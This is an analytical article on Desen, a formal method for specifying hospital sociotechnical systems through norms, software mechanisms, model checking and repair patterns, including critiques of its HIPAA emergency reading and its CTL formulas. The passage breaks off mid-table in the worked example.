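# Desen: specifying sociotechnical systems through patterns of regulation and control

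## What Desen is for and how its procedure runs

Desen (Turkish for "pattern") is a method for specifying sociotechnical systems, in which people and organizations interact through and about software. An analyst writes down what the software allows and what the people and organizations may expect of each other. A program then checks whether the two together meet the stakeholders' requirements. Where they do not, the analyst repairs the specification with templates from a catalog. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2019) presented the method in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* and explained most of it through the case of a hospital in a disaster.

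### The hospital and its two tiers

A national emergency brings the hospital more patients than its staff can treat, so it takes on physicians from outside. Disaster guidelines from the American College of Emergency Physicians include expanding staff capacity and relaxing privacy requirements. The outside physicians need patient data. According to Kafalı and colleagues, a physician ordinarily needs the patient's consent both to open an electronic health record and to share its contents with the family. An unconscious patient cannot give that consent.

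Software can handle part of this. The hospital issues credentials by role, and its records system can open a record when the patient has consented, or open the records of all emergency patients once a national emergency covers the hospital's area. But access control cannot stop a physician who has read a record from repeating its contents to anyone. The hospital can, however, forbid the physician to disclose protected health information (PHI), the patient data covered by the US health privacy law HIPAA, and hold the physician accountable for complying.

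Kafalı and colleagues therefore split the specification into two tiers. The technical tier holds mechanisms, which are software functions, each with a condition that enables it and a list of the facts it changes. The social tier holds norms, which are conditional expectations directed from one party to another. Control through mechanisms, called regimentation, makes an action possible or impossible. Control through norms, called regulation, leaves the parties able to break a norm but accountable if they do. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot drew this distinction in 1993, in work on law and computer systems.

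The parties in the social tier are called agents. Each agent is autonomous and represents a stakeholder, and it need not be an AI model. The five agents in the hospital case are the physician, outside physician, hospital, patient and family. The abstract calls agents "computational entities", but in the examples the word mostly refers to the people and the organization themselves. At design time, the specification names only roles, such as "physician", and particular agents fill them when the system runs.

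Accountability in this scheme always links two named parties. When the hospital prohibits an outside physician from disclosing PHI, the physician is accountable to the hospital for complying. Many earlier accounts of norms in computer science named the party bound by a norm but not the party to whom it was owed. Naming both shows who may complain about a violation. In this example the hospital may complain, but the patient whose data are at stake may not, because the patient is not a party to the prohibition.

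Regimenting every rule that software can enforce may make a system less safe. *Revani* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2016), an earlier version of the method, gives the example of a computer that logs its user out after a short idle time. The rule protects records on an unattended screen, but it also interrupts clinicians at work. Some respond by storing the password in the browser, which leaves the records less safe than a looser rule might have. Regulation has the opposite weakness, since people may not follow a norm. The analyst therefore has to decide which tier each rule belongs in, and Desen is meant to let them consider both tiers when doing so.

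### What the emergency waiver lifts

The hospital case relies on a reading of HIPAA that is broader than the law. Kafalı and colleagues write that in emergencies "the HIPAA rules are waived to authorize physicians to inform a patient's family", but the bulletin they cite, *HIPAA Privacy in Emergency Situations* (2014), describes something narrower. The US Department of Health and Human Services issued it in light of the Ebola outbreak.

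The Secretary of HHS can waive the sanctions and penalties a hospital would otherwise face for breaking any of five listed provisions of HIPAA's Privacy Rule, including the requirement to get a patient's agreement before speaking with family members and the patient's right to request confidential communications. The Secretary can do this only after the President has declared an emergency or disaster and the Secretary has declared a public health emergency. The waiver applies only in the emergency area and only to hospitals that have started a disaster protocol. It lasts up to 72 hours from the start of the protocol, or until either declaration ends, if that is sooner.

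The waiver leaves the duty itself in place. Its statute, the U.S. Code's *Authority to waive requirements during national emergencies*, refers to "sanctions and penalties that arise from noncompliance" with these provisions. HHS's general page *Emergency Situations* states, "The Privacy Rule remains in effect." In fairness to Desen, the 2014 bulletin also says more loosely that the Secretary "may waive certain provisions", just before it narrows this to penalties.

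Much of what happens in the hospital case needs no waiver. According to HHS, a hospital may disclose PHI for treatment at any time without the patient's authorization, and consultation between providers counts as treatment. If a patient is incapacitated, the hospital may also inform the family when, in its professional judgment, this is in the patient's best interest. The finished specification in *Desen* forbids a physician to share PHI with an outside physician without consent unless there is an emergency. A hospital may adopt this stricter rule, but HIPAA does not require it.

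The formal version of the case gets the trigger right. An emergency exists in the model once the President and the Secretary have both declared it, and the hospital must be in the emergency area during the emergency period. The model omits the Secretary's separate decision to issue a waiver, the disaster protocol and the 72-hour limit. It also waives the duty itself instead of the penalty for breaching it. In an emergency, the prohibition on telling the family no longer applies, and patients lose their authorization to request confidential communications. A faithful version would keep the norm and suspend the sanction for breaking it, but Desen cannot express this because its formal language has no sanctions.

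The difference would matter to a hospital that copied the specification. On the fourth day after its disaster protocol started, with the emergency still running, the specification would let a physician brief the family of a patient who is awake and objects, but HHS could by then penalize the hospital for it. The Desen model also cannot represent an emergency that is declared retroactively, because in the model an emergency begins only when both declarations are in. According to HHS (2026), the Secretary declared on April 21, 2026 that a public health emergency had existed in Hawaii since March 10 because of storms and flooding, and waived penalties on the same terms as in the 2014 bulletin.

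This affects how much a successful check is worth, but it doesn't count against the method itself, because an analyst could write better requirements and run the same procedure on them.

### The five steps

Desen's procedure starts after the analyst has elicited the requirements, which are the properties that stakeholders want the whole system to have, and drafted a set of initial designs. Kafalı and colleagues state that they do not tackle elicitation. The HIPAA example shows why elicitation matters, since a program can test a design against a requirement as written but cannot detect that the requirement misstates the law.

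From there the procedure has five steps.

1. The analyst verifies the designs against the requirements with a model checker, a program that searches all states of a formal model to see whether a stated property holds.
2. If some designs leave requirements unmet, the analyst sets up a simulation. The requirements supply the settings for the environment, and the designs supply those for norms and mechanisms.
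3. The analyst drops the designs that do badly in the simulation.
4. The analyst changes the remaining designs with refinement patterns, which are templates for altering a norm or a mechanism so that the system can meet a requirement it has missed.
5. The analyst goes back to the first step with the changed designs.

The procedure returns to the start because a repair can break something that worked before. Suppose a first design for the hospital forbids physicians to share PHI without consent, whether with third parties, outside physicians or the family. The model checker confirms that the design keeps PHI from third parties, but finds that it fails another requirement, that physicians be able to inform the family in an emergency. The analyst therefore relaxes the prohibition for emergencies. Outside physicians can now receive PHI, but no norm binds them, so the design no longer meets the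 requirement to keep PHI from third parties. The analyst adds a prohibition for outside physicians and checks again.

Verification checks whether the requirements follow if the agents keep their norms. In the simulation, physicians break norms at a rate that the experimenter sets, and the program counts the consequences for patients and for privacy. A design can pass verification and still do poorly in simulation, for instance because it relies heavily on people who often fail to comply.

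The order of the steps is open to question, though. The analyst discards weak designs before trying to repair them, so step three may eliminate a design that needed only one small change. This saves labor when there are many candidates, but with only two or three, it seems safer to try the patterns first. Desen also gives no cut-off for a bad simulation result, so the analyst must decide, for example, how many unauthorized disclosures are too many.

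The notation is a practical obstacle. The analyst has to write requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for what must or may happen over time, and write a model in the model checker's input language. Kafalı and colleagues mention that a wrapper tool would hide these details but leave its development outside the article's scope. An appendix sketches a more readable notation for specifications. Until someone builds the wrapper tool, the procedure suits analysts who are comfortable with formal logic or work with someone who is.

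### From Revani to Desen

The authors came to Desen from research on multiagent systems and security. Kafalı earned a doctorate at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul in 2012, was a postdoctoral researcher at North Carolina State University from 2015 to 2017, and became a lecturer at the University of Kent in January 2018. When *Revani* appeared, Ajmeri was a doctoral student at North Carolina State and Singh was a professor there. Singh also co-directed the university's Science of Security Lablet, a research program funded by the US Department of Defense. The University of Bristol's record of *Desen* (2019) listed 18 Scopus citations on August 25, 2026, a modest number for an article nearly seven years old.

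Revani (short for "Revision and Verification of Normative Specifications") came out in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in the autumn of 2016. It uses the same hospital, the same two tiers and the same three types of norm. It also contains the idea on which Desen's verification depends. In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson had described the task of requirements engineering with a short formula:

assumptions, mechanisms ⊢ requirements

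The symbol ⊢ means that what stands on the left is enough to guarantee what stands on the right. If the software does what its specification says, and the assumptions about the world hold, the system meets its requirements. In *Revani*, Kafalı and colleagues add a term:

assumptions, mechanisms, norms ⊢ requirements

The guarantee now also depends on the parties following their norms. This makes it weaker than a guarantee from software alone, but it covers requirements that software alone cannot ensure, such as that no one repeats what a record contains. Revani also lets the analyst drop the assumption that parties follow their norms and see which requirements then fail. For example, if a physician commits to logging out but never does, the model checker produces a sequence of events in which the session stays open.

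Revani's catalog has six patterns. Three relax a norm by widening an authorization, lightening a commitment or narrowing a prohibition. Two others combine such a relaxation with a new commitment or prohibition that guards against its misuse. The sixth loosens the condition under which a software mechanism works.

Desen also includes a tool that suggests revisions. In a trial, the tool started from a specification meant to reflect emergency medicine before a 2003 revision of the HIPAA privacy rule. That specification met only one of four requirements. It kept PHI from being disclosed, but it gave physicians no access to records without consent, did not let them inform families in a disaster and did not require them to log out. The tool reached a specification that met all four. It first gave physicians another way to access the record, through the emergency department's computer, then added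 a commitment to log out after use, and finally replaced two prohibitions with a weaker one against disclosure to outsiders.

Kafalı and colleagues call this process sound but not complete. It is sound because any revision the tool suggests for a requirement satisfies that requirement. It is incomplete because the tool may miss a revision that exists. An analyst can therefore rely on a suggestion, within the limits of the model, but the lack of one does not prove that the stakeholders' requirements cannot be met.

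Desen's main addition to Revani is a larger catalog of patterns. Some tighten norms and mechanisms, where Revani's mostly loosened them. Others move control between the tiers. One of these loosens a software restriction and adds a norm to compensate, and another replaces a norm with software. Kafalı and colleagues present the patterns that move control between tiers as unique to Desen. They also added a simulated hospital and a study with graduate students. In the abstract, they claim that Desen brings the social dimension into formal verification "unlike previous approaches", but Revani had done so three years earlier, so the contrast fits other groups' work better than their own.

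The later article offers less automation than one might expect. It describes the search for a repair as a planning problem, in which each pattern is a possible move and the goal is a specification that meets every requirement. It treats more sophisticated planning techniques as out of scope and leaves comprehensive tool support for the larger catalog to future work.

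## Writing down norms, accountability and sanctions

A Desen specification is a list of norms, mechanisms and domain assumptions. The analyst builds all of them from short names for conditions, such as `consent` or `emergency`, each of which is true or false at any given moment.

### Three types of norm

A norm has the form

`n(subject, object, antecedent, consequent)`

The letter n stands for the type: c for a commitment, p for a prohibition, a for an authorization. The subject is the party who makes the commitment or receives the prohibition or authorization, and the object is the party toward whom the norm holds. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force. The consequent is the outcome that the norm is about. Kafalı and colleagues give these examples from the hospital:

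- `c(physician, hospital, emergency, operate)`. The physician commits to the hospital to operate on patients in an emergency.
- `p(physician, hospital, true, share_PHI_thirdparty)`. The hospital prohibits the physician from disclosing PHI to third parties. The antecedent "true" means that the prohibition always applies.
- `a(physician, hospital, consent, EHR ∨ operate)`. If the patient consents, the hospital authorizes the physician to open the electronic health record (EHR) or to operate. The symbol ∨ means "or".

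A norm starts out conditional if its antecedent does not hold yet, and detached, meaning in force, if it already holds. A conditional norm becomes detached when its antecedent comes true, and expires if the antecedent can no longer come true. A detached norm can end up satisfied or violated. Expired, satisfied and violated norms never change state again.

| | Commitment to operate | Prohibition on disclosure | Authorization to open the record or operate |
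|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Before an emergency | Never | Before the patient consents |
| Detached | Once an emergency exists | From the start | Once the patient consents |
| Satisfied | The physician operates | Disclosure can no longer happen | The physician opens the record or operates |
| Violated | The physician can no longer operate in time | The physician discloses PHI | The hospital blocks the physician |
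| Expired | Only if an emergency becomes impossible | Never | The patient can no longer consent |
| Accountable party | Physician, to the hospital | Physician, to the hospital | Hospital, to the physician |

Desen expresses deadlines through the complements of events rather than in a separate slot. Every event has a complement, which means that the event never occurs. The complement of `operate` can mean, for example, that the physician did not operate within the time allowed. Once the complement holds, the physician has violated the commitment, and operating late does not undo the violation.

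By contrast, the physician satisfies the prohibition only when disclosure has become impossible, so a physician who has kept quiet for years is still bound by it.

In an authorization, the accountable party is the object. A hospital that authorizes access must not block it, and a physician who has the patient's consent but cannot open the record may complain to the hospital. The analyst does not need to add a separate commitment by the hospital to provide access. However, if the life cycle is read literally, a physician who opens the record makes the consequent "EHR ∨ operate" true and so satisfies the authorization, even if the hospital then bars the operation. An analyst who wants the hospital to allow both actions should write two authorizations.

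An authorization in Desen also doesn't forbid anything. A physician who opens the record without consent does not violate the authorization, so the analyst must add a prohibition or a software control to rule this out. Desen bases its norms on the model in Singh's 2013 paper *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, but in that model, someone who acts when the condition does not hold violates the authorization. An authorization copied from Singh's model into Desen would therefore no longer limit the physician.

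### Mechanisms and domain assumptions

A mechanism has the form `m(enabler, add, delete)`, where the enabler is the condition under which the mechanism can run, the add list holds the facts it makes true and the delete list holds the facts it makes false. Three simple cases are:

- `m(true, {consent}, {})`, which lets a patient sign a consent form electronically at any time;
- `m(password, {logged_in}, {})`, which lets a user who has supplied the password log in;
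- `m(logged_in, {}, {logged_in})`, which lets the user log out again.

When the enabler holds, the mechanism may run but does not have to. If it runs, the new state consists of the old facts plus the add list, minus the delete list. No fact may appear in both lists, so the result is never ambiguous. At most one agent acts at a time.

The notation specifies two parties for a norm but none for a mechanism. Kafalı and colleagues describe the consent mechanism as one for patients, but the notation doesn't stop a physician from signing in the patient's place. An analyst who wants to prevent this has to build the restriction into the enabler, for instance by requiring the fact `patient_credentials`.

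Domain assumptions state what holds in the world regardless of what the software does. The analyst writes each one as a pair ⟨h, b⟩, which means that h is true whenever b is true. For example, ⟨¬logged_in, power_failure⟩ means that nobody is logged in during a power failure (¬ means "not").

An assumption and a mechanism in the finished hospital specification appear to clash. The specification assumes ⟨¬consent, emergency⟩, on the grounds that the hospital cannot obtain consent from patients in a national emergency. But the consent mechanism is always enabled. Taken literally, the specification lets a patient sign during an emergency, which breaks the assumption. Consent given before the emergency would break it too. The analyst could disable signing during an emergency and delete `consent` when the emergency begins, but dropping the assumption would be more realistic, since many patients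 in a national emergency are awake and able to consent.

The assumption with the largest effect concerns trust:

⟨¬con, p(sbj, obj, ant, con) ∧ ant ∧ trustworthy(sbj)⟩

The abbreviations stand for the four slots of a norm, and ∧ means "and". One assumption is that if a prohibition is in force and its subject is trustworthy, the subject does not do what is forbidden. A matching assumption is that trustworthy parties carry out their commitments. In the hospital specification, physicians and outside physicians are always trustworthy.

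Desen's language allows for violations, but together these assumptions rule out every breach by a physician. The specification's guarantees therefore hold only for a hospital where no physician ever discloses PHI against the rules. The assumption is also coarse, because it covers everyone in a role. Kafalı and colleagues note that John may be a trustworthy physician even if not all physicians are, and they suggest extending the language to name individuals. They also mention that trustworthiness could vary by norm, which would suit a hospital, where an analyst might reasonably trust physicians to treat patients but not to log out of every computer.

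### Choosing between a norm and a mechanism

The analyst has to write some rules as norms because software cannot control the actions they govern. In Singh's 2013 article, software controls what participants do inside the system, and prohibitions cover what they do outside it, such as repeating what a record contains.

Kafalı and colleagues propose two rules of thumb for choosing between a norm and a mechanism when either would work. Implementing a mechanism costs more than enforcing a norm, but the risk that people will violate a norm is greater than the risk that a mechanism will malfunction. A tight budget therefore favors a norm, and the prospect of serious harm favors a mechanism.

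Desen gives the example of a photocopier whose cache nobody erased, which led to the disclosure of more than 300,000 patient records in 2010. People forget dull, repetitive tasks such as clearing a cache, so this one is a good candidate for a software mechanism. For public computers, Desen replaces the physician's commitment to clear the cache with a plugin that does it automatically, and prohibits physicians from removing the plugin, so clearing the cache still depends partly on a norm.

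The rules of thumb are rough because, as the authors acknowledge, they ignore what a particular norm or mechanism is about. The rule about cost is also doubtful as a general claim. Enforcing a norm means detecting and responding to breaches year after year, and a plugin may well be cheaper. Desen's language does not describe enforcement, so it gives the analyst little help in estimating this cost.

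### What happens after a violation

Suppose a hospital adopts `p(physician, hospital, true, publish_PHI_online)` and a physician posts a patient's record online. The prohibition was in force from the start, so the physician violates it immediately. The norm specifies that the physician is accountable to the hospital, and for what. But the model doesn't determine what happens next. The hospital might reprimand the physician, suspend the physician's access or do nothing, and nobody has a stated duty to take the post down or compensate the patient.

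The three norm types in Desen's language do not include sanctions, which are negative or positive reactions to breaking or keeping a norm. Kafalı and colleagues discuss sanctions as a means of regulation in their introduction, and in their conclusion they list sanctions as a future extension that would deter violations and provide compensation.

An analyst could imitate a sanction with a commitment, such as `c(hospital, patient, publish_PHI_online, suspend_access)`. The hospital would then be committed to the patient to suspend the access of any physician who published PHI online, and the patient could complain if it didn't. However, the commitment would apply whenever a physician published PHI online, even if doing so violated no prohibition. If the analyst later relaxed the prohibition to allow publication in some cases, the hospital would still have to suspend physicians for publishing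 in those cases. And as long as the specification assumes that physicians are trustworthy, none of them publishes PHI, so the commitment never comes into force.

Singh's 2013 model includes both sanction and power as norm types. He developed it for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which research institutions share instruments and data. In one of his examples, a community of users prohibits its members from sharing its resources with outsiders. A separate sanction has the violation of that prohibition as its antecedent and the member's expulsion as its consequent. Because the antecedent is the violation itself, conduct that the prohibition allows does not trigger the penalty.

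A power is the ability to change norms, usually by declaring the change, and it differs from an authorization. Singh describes an administrator who has the power to create accounts but must not do so without approval. If the administrator creates one anyway, the account exists, though the organization may revoke it and punish the administrator. In Singh's model, whoever applies a sanction must have both the power and the authorization to do so. Each norm also has an organization as its context, and that organization can hear complaints. In the hospital case, an analyst could write that a physician who violates the prohibition on publishing loses access to records, and that the hospital has the power to withdraw that access.

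A fixed penalty does not suit every violation. Singh imagines a researcher who breaks an agreement by telling the press about a severe algae bloom. The organization absolves the researcher because the public was in danger. Someone has to make that judgment, so sanctions need a process for deciding them as well as a notation for writing them down.

Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, proposed one. Ajmeri and Singh, two of the authors of Desen, took part in that work. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, summarize the process as five functions that draw on two stores of information. A store called De Jure holds the norms and the available sanctions, and a store called De Facto holds the history of sanctions and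 their outcomes. For the physician who posts a record, the process would run like this:

1. The detector notices the post.
2. The evaluator looks up the prohibition, establishes that the physician has violated it, and uses the history to decide which sanction to apply, if any.
3. The executor applies the sanction, for instance by suspending the physician's access.
4. The controller watches whether the sanction has the intended effect.
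5. The legislator changes the norms or sanctions if the history suggests that they work badly.

Of all this, a Desen specification provides only the norms in the De Jure store.

Yan and colleagues also designed a programming language in which sanctions have their own rules and conditions. In their example, an agent called Alice incurs a fine if she misses a deadline, unless she is in an emergency. A second agent, Bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine, or he faces removal from the system. A rule like this could also express the HIPAA waiver, which lifts the penalty but not the duty.

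### Accountability in later work

*Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems* (Chopra and Singh, 2021) treats accountability and punishment as separate ideas. It defines accountability as the standing of one party, the account-taker, to call on another, the account-giver, to explain its actions. For example, a nurse who saves a life with a prohibited drug has to account for the violation but may deserve a reward. By this definition, Desen can represent accountability without sanctions, since its norms show who may demand an explanation from whom. But it has no step in which the physician gives that explanation or the hospital judges it.

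Chopra and Singh build on Singh's 2013 norms and do not cite Desen. Like Desen, they hold the party who grants an authorization accountable for ensuring that the other party can use it. They keep power as a type and divide commitments into promises and claims of fact. A nurse who calls a Code Blue, for example, vouches that the patient is in cardiac arrest. Chopra and Singh have no separate type for sanctions and write them as further commitments. For example, a hospital could commit to demoting a charge nurse who fails to mark a clean bed as available.

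Chopra and Singh apply the model to Joanna Abraham and Madhu Reddy's earlier study of patient transfers in a 501-bed academic hospital. Departments there often failed to report free beds, in part because nurses near the end of a shift wanted to avoid an hour of cumbersome work. Chopra and Singh would have the receiving department commit to the hospital to report each bed as soon as it comes free. Patients also arrived from the emergency department with incomplete lab work. Chopra and Singh would have that department commit to the patient that it will complete the lab work, and would give employees the power to decline assignments beyond their capacity. Without that power, the commitment might only make overworked staff answerable for something they could not do. The exercise shows that the notation can make unclear responsibilities explicit, but not that transfers would improve, because Chopra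 and Singh did not try the norms in the hospital. They also say that nobody can force autonomous parties to comply.

*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) cites Desen and the 2013 article for its model of a sociotechnical system. Singh considers software agents that act for people, such as an app that posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. The friends also have a stake in the picture, so the agent needs their consent as well as Alice's. Singh treats consent as an act by which one person gives another a power. To consent validly, a person must communicate their consent, act freely, hold true and complete beliefs about the relevant facts, and be mentally fit to decide. The other party must not mislead or dominate them.

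In Desen, by contrast, consent is a single fact that becomes true when the patient signs. A specification therefore does not distinguish a patient who understood the form from one who signed it under pressure. An analyst could add facts for some of Singh's conditions, but software could not easily establish whether a patient felt free to refuse. Singh presents these conditions as a research agenda and does not provide a formal language for them.

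In November 2024, 78 participants from government, universities and industry also discussed the problem of proving what happened, at a workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes accountability as running from prevention through violation, detection, evidence and judgment to punishment. Desen's mechanisms belong to prevention, and its norms define what counts as a violation. Its notation covers little of the other stages. Albiston and colleagues report a large gap between the rules on the books and authorities' ability to detect possible violations in complex digital systems. They also find that many organizations practice "symbolic compliance", in which their conduct may not match their public claims or audit reports.

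Chopra and Singh advise analysts to write requirements that mention only facts both parties can observe. The prohibition on disclosing PHI to third parties often fails this test, because a hospital seldom learns what a physician says in private. The hospital can at least log who opened each record. In Desen's notation, the analyst could write `m(consent, {EHR, access_logged}, {})`, a mechanism that opens the record and logs the access in the same step.

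## Checking a specification and repairing it with patterns

Desen checks whether the requirements follow from the assumptions, mechanisms and norms taken together. In Zave and Jackson's older formula, an analyst could only treat "physicians do not disclose PHI" as an assumption about the world, like one about power failures. Zave describes that work as showing that requirements are about the environment alone, which in a hospital includes what people do.

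### From a specification to a searchable model

Kafalı and colleagues state requirements in computation tree logic (CTL). In CTL, time branches: several next states may follow from any state, and each branch is one way that events could unfold. The hospital case needs three operators, all of which include the present state:

- `AG p` means that p holds in every state on every branch.
- `AF p` means that every branch sooner or later reaches a state where p holds.
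- `EF p` means that at least one branch reaches a state where p holds.

A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Desen's definition starts from the facts that always hold and adds a state for every result that a mechanism can produce. Taken strictly, this definition gives the finished hospital specification only two states, one with consent and one without, because people, rather than mechanisms, bring about facts such as `share_PHI_family` and `president_declare`.

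The translation into NuSMV, the model checker used in the paper, avoids this problem. NuSMV lets a variable without a rule take any value at each step, so the model includes disclosures and declarations of emergency. But the translation differs from the definitions in another way. When a mechanism's enabler holds, the facts on its add list may become true and the facts on its delete list must become false, whereas both effects are optional in the definitions.

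For each norm, the translation also creates a variable that records whether the norm is satisfied. For a commitment or an authorization, this variable becomes true when the consequent happens. For a prohibition, it becomes true when a separate variable indicates that the forbidden act never happens.

A reader cannot rerun the hospital check from the listing in the accepted manuscript. The listing defines one prohibition's satisfaction variable three times, apparently instead of defining a separate variable for each of three prohibitions, and NuSMV accepts only one definition per variable. The listing also omits the emergency exceptions from two of the prohibitions.

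### When a specification counts as correct

Under Desen's Definition 6, a specification is correct with respect to a requirement r if it meets three conditions:

1. All the assumptions hold in the model.
2. In at least one state, all the norms are satisfied.
3. For every norm n, the formula `AG sat_n → AF r` is true, where `sat_n` means that n is satisfied.

The second condition catches norms that contradict each other, such as a commitment to inform the family and an unconditional prohibition on doing so.

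Kafalı and colleagues explain the third condition with a diagram. The check discards states where someone has violated a norm. When a branch reaches a state that satisfies all norms, the check tests whether every continuation meets the requirement. A positive result therefore shows what holds if the parties comply, but gives no evidence that they will.

In Revani's second mode, Kafalı and colleagues let the parties break their norms. A hospital could use results from this mode to decide which norms to supervise most closely. Definition 6 has no counterpart to this mode, and the Desen article leaves further study of violations to future work.

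The printed formula does not match the explanation. `AG` covers only `sat_n`, so the formula means "if n is satisfied in every state, r eventually holds". Every satisfaction variable in the hospital model starts out false, so the "if" part is false, the formula is true for any r, and every requirement passes. The authors probably meant `AG (sat_n → AF r)`, since they place the brackets this way when they define domain assumptions.

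Moving the brackets leaves other problems. The formula checks each norm separately, while the explanation requires all of them to be satisfied together. Suppose staff physicians comply with their prohibition on disclosure but an outside physician violates a similar one. Under the formula, this case counts against the specification because one norm is satisfied and the requirement still fails, but the explanation excludes it because the other norm is violated.

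The word "eventually" also weakens any requirement that something must never happen. `AF AG ¬disclose` is true if every branch reaches a point after which nobody discloses anything. A physician who disclosed a record on Monday and disclosed nothing afterwards would pass, unless the model kept the disclosure as a permanent fact. The translation has no rule that makes disclosures permanent.

Even the explanation fails for one of the hospital's own requirements. A prohibition is satisfied only when the forbidden act can no longer happen. The finished specification prohibits physicians from informing the family without consent, except in an emergency. Once this prohibition is satisfied, nobody can inform the family, even in an emergency. The hospital requires that physicians be able to do so in an emergency, so this requirement fails in exactly the states that the check examines. The NuSMV translation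 can miss this conflict because it has no rule linking the variable for "never informs the family" to the one for informing them.

Revani's first mode offers a better definition because it keeps only the branches on which the parties follow their norms. The analyst can then test the requirement from the initial state. A branch without violations is kept even if some norms are not yet satisfied. A ban on disclosure applies to the whole branch.

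### Norm strength and the catalog

When a requirement fails, the analyst looks for a change to the norms or mechanisms. Most of the patterns for norms rely on comparing the strength of two norms of the same type between the same parties. The first norm has antecedent r and consequent u, and the second has antecedent s and consequent v. The symbol ⊢ means "entails".

- The first commitment is stronger if s ⊢ r and u ⊢ v. It applies at least as widely and requires at least as much.
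- The first prohibition is stronger if s ⊢ r and v ⊢ u. It applies at least as widely and forbids at least as much.
- The first authorization is stronger under the same condition as a prohibition. It applies at least as widely and permits at least as much.

For example, a commitment to operate and do clinic duty at all times is stronger than a commitment to operate in emergencies. A stronger authorization gives its subject more freedom, so it may well make the system less secure. Some pairs of norms cannot be ranked, such as a commitment to operate in emergencies and a commitment to do clinic duty at all times.

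Kafalı and colleagues state that satisfying a norm also satisfies all weaker ones. This is true of commitments and prohibitions, but not of authorizations. For example, one authorization might cover both a physician's own patients and other patients, while a weaker one covers only the physician's own. A physician who opens the record of a patient who isn't their own satisfies the first authorization but not the second.

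The catalog has seven groups of patterns:

| Group | Patterns | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | Liability, Grant, Denial | Replace a commitment, authorization or prohibition, respectively, with a stronger one |
| Weakening | Release of Liability, Revoke, Accessibility | Replace a commitment, authorization or prohibition, respectively, with a weaker one |
| Amendment | Responsibility, Limitation | Widen an authorization and add a commitment, or weaken a prohibition and add another prohibition |
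| Spawn | Spawn | Create a new norm |
| Overseer | Succeed, NotSucceed | Commit a second party to seeing that a commitment is kept or a prohibition is not broken |
| Operational | Enabler, Blocker, Spawn | Widen or narrow a mechanism's enabling condition, or create a mechanism |
| Sociotechnical | Normify, Mechanize | Shift control from software to a norm, or from a norm to software |

The Responsibility pattern suits a hospital that wants physicians to read records on their phones. The hospital widens the physicians' authorization, and the physicians commit to locking their phones. The Enabler pattern suits software that opens the record of another physician's patient only with consent. The analyst changes that condition to "consent or emergency".

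The Overseer pattern for prohibitions commits the second party, the overseer, to `¬u`, where u is the forbidden act. Nobody has done u at the outset, so `¬u` is already true. Under Desen's life cycle, the overseer therefore satisfies the commitment as soon as it comes into force and owes nothing afterwards. The analyst should instead use the complement of u, which means that u never happens.

### Moving control between software and people

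Normify loosens a software restriction and adds a commitment to cover the gap. In Desen's example, a computer logs physicians out after 15 minutes of inactivity:

`m(inactive_15, {}, {logged_in})`

The analyst changes the limit to two hours and adds a commitment to log out before leaving the computer unattended:

`m(inactive_120, {}, {logged_in})`

`c(physician, hospital, unattended, ¬logged_in)`

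The pattern also assumes that physicians are trustworthy and so keep this commitment.

The reason for loosening such controls comes from interviews and observations with hundreds of medical workers, reported by Koppel, Smith and colleagues in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015). At one hospital, clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors that detected whether anyone was at the computer. At another, the most junior member of a team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. A physician whose dictation system timed out after five minutes estimated that logging back in took almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day.

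The same fieldwork casts doubt on the commitment that Normify adds. Koppel and colleagues also report that physicians ordered medications for the wrong patient because someone had left a computer logged in. They cite an earlier study in which clinicians left sessions open for the next person as a "professional courtesy", and nurses put sweaters or signs with their names on computers to avoid logging out. If people behave like this, extending the limit to two hours adds convenience but leaves records exposed for longer. The fieldwork shows that workarounds are common, but it doesn't measure whether a longer limit with a commitment works better than a short one.

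Normify's printed condition also contradicts its example, in which the idle limit rises from 15 minutes to two hours. If r is the old enabling condition and s the new one, the article requires r ⊢ s, but being idle for 15 minutes does not entail being idle for 120. The condition should be s ⊢ r, because a restriction becomes looser when it applies in fewer cases, and the example satisfies this corrected condition. A tool that followed the printed condition would reject the two-hour limit and could shorten the limit to five minutes.

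Mechanize does the opposite and replaces a norm with software, such as the plugin that clears the cache of a public computer. In Desen's model, a mechanism that adds a fact may or may not run, so on some branches the plugin never clears the cache. A requirement that every public computer's cache eventually be cleared could therefore pass with a trustworthy physician's commitment and fail after Mechanize replaces that commitment with the plugin. The analyst has to add the assumption that the plugin works.

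The photocopier breach that Desen cites supports automation less clearly than the paper suggests. According to HHS, Affinity Health Plan returned leased copiers without erasing their hard drives. The company settled for $1,215,780. HHS also found that the company had left the drives out of its risk analysis and had no working procedures for returning them. Automatic erasure could have prevented the breach, but so might a clear duty to wipe the drives, which the analyst would create with Spawn.

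### Repairing the hospital specification

The worked example starts from a specification that is too rigid for an emergency. It prohibits physicians from sharing PHI with third parties, outside physicians or the family unless the patient consents. It authorizes patients to request confidential communications at any time, and such a request overrides their consent to share PHI. The hospital has three requirements:

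- R-Disclose: nobody shares PHI with third parties without consent. `AG ¬(¬consent ∧ share_PHI_thirdparty)`
- R-Share: in an emergency, physicians can inform the family without consent. `EF (emergency ∧ ¬consent ∧ share_PHI_family)`
- R-Communication: patients can request confidential communications outside an emergency, and there are no such communications during one. `EF (¬emergency ∧ confidential_communication)` and `AG (emergency → AF ¬confidential_communication)`

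Some of these formulas are weaker than the written requirements they formalize. R-Share holds if a physician can inform the family in a single emergency on a single branch. Revani's stricter version required sharing to be possible from every point at which a disaster exists. The second formula of R-Communication requires only that confidential communications stop at some later point, while the written requirement rules them out throughout an emergency.

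According to Kafalı and colleagues, the initial specification meets R-Disclose but fails R-Share and the second half of R-Communication. They offer two repairs:

| Step | Norm-based repair | Mechanism-based repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accessibility: split the prohibition into three, and lift those on outside physicians and family in an emergency | Mechanize: replace the prohibition with software that blocks all three kinds of sharing without consent |
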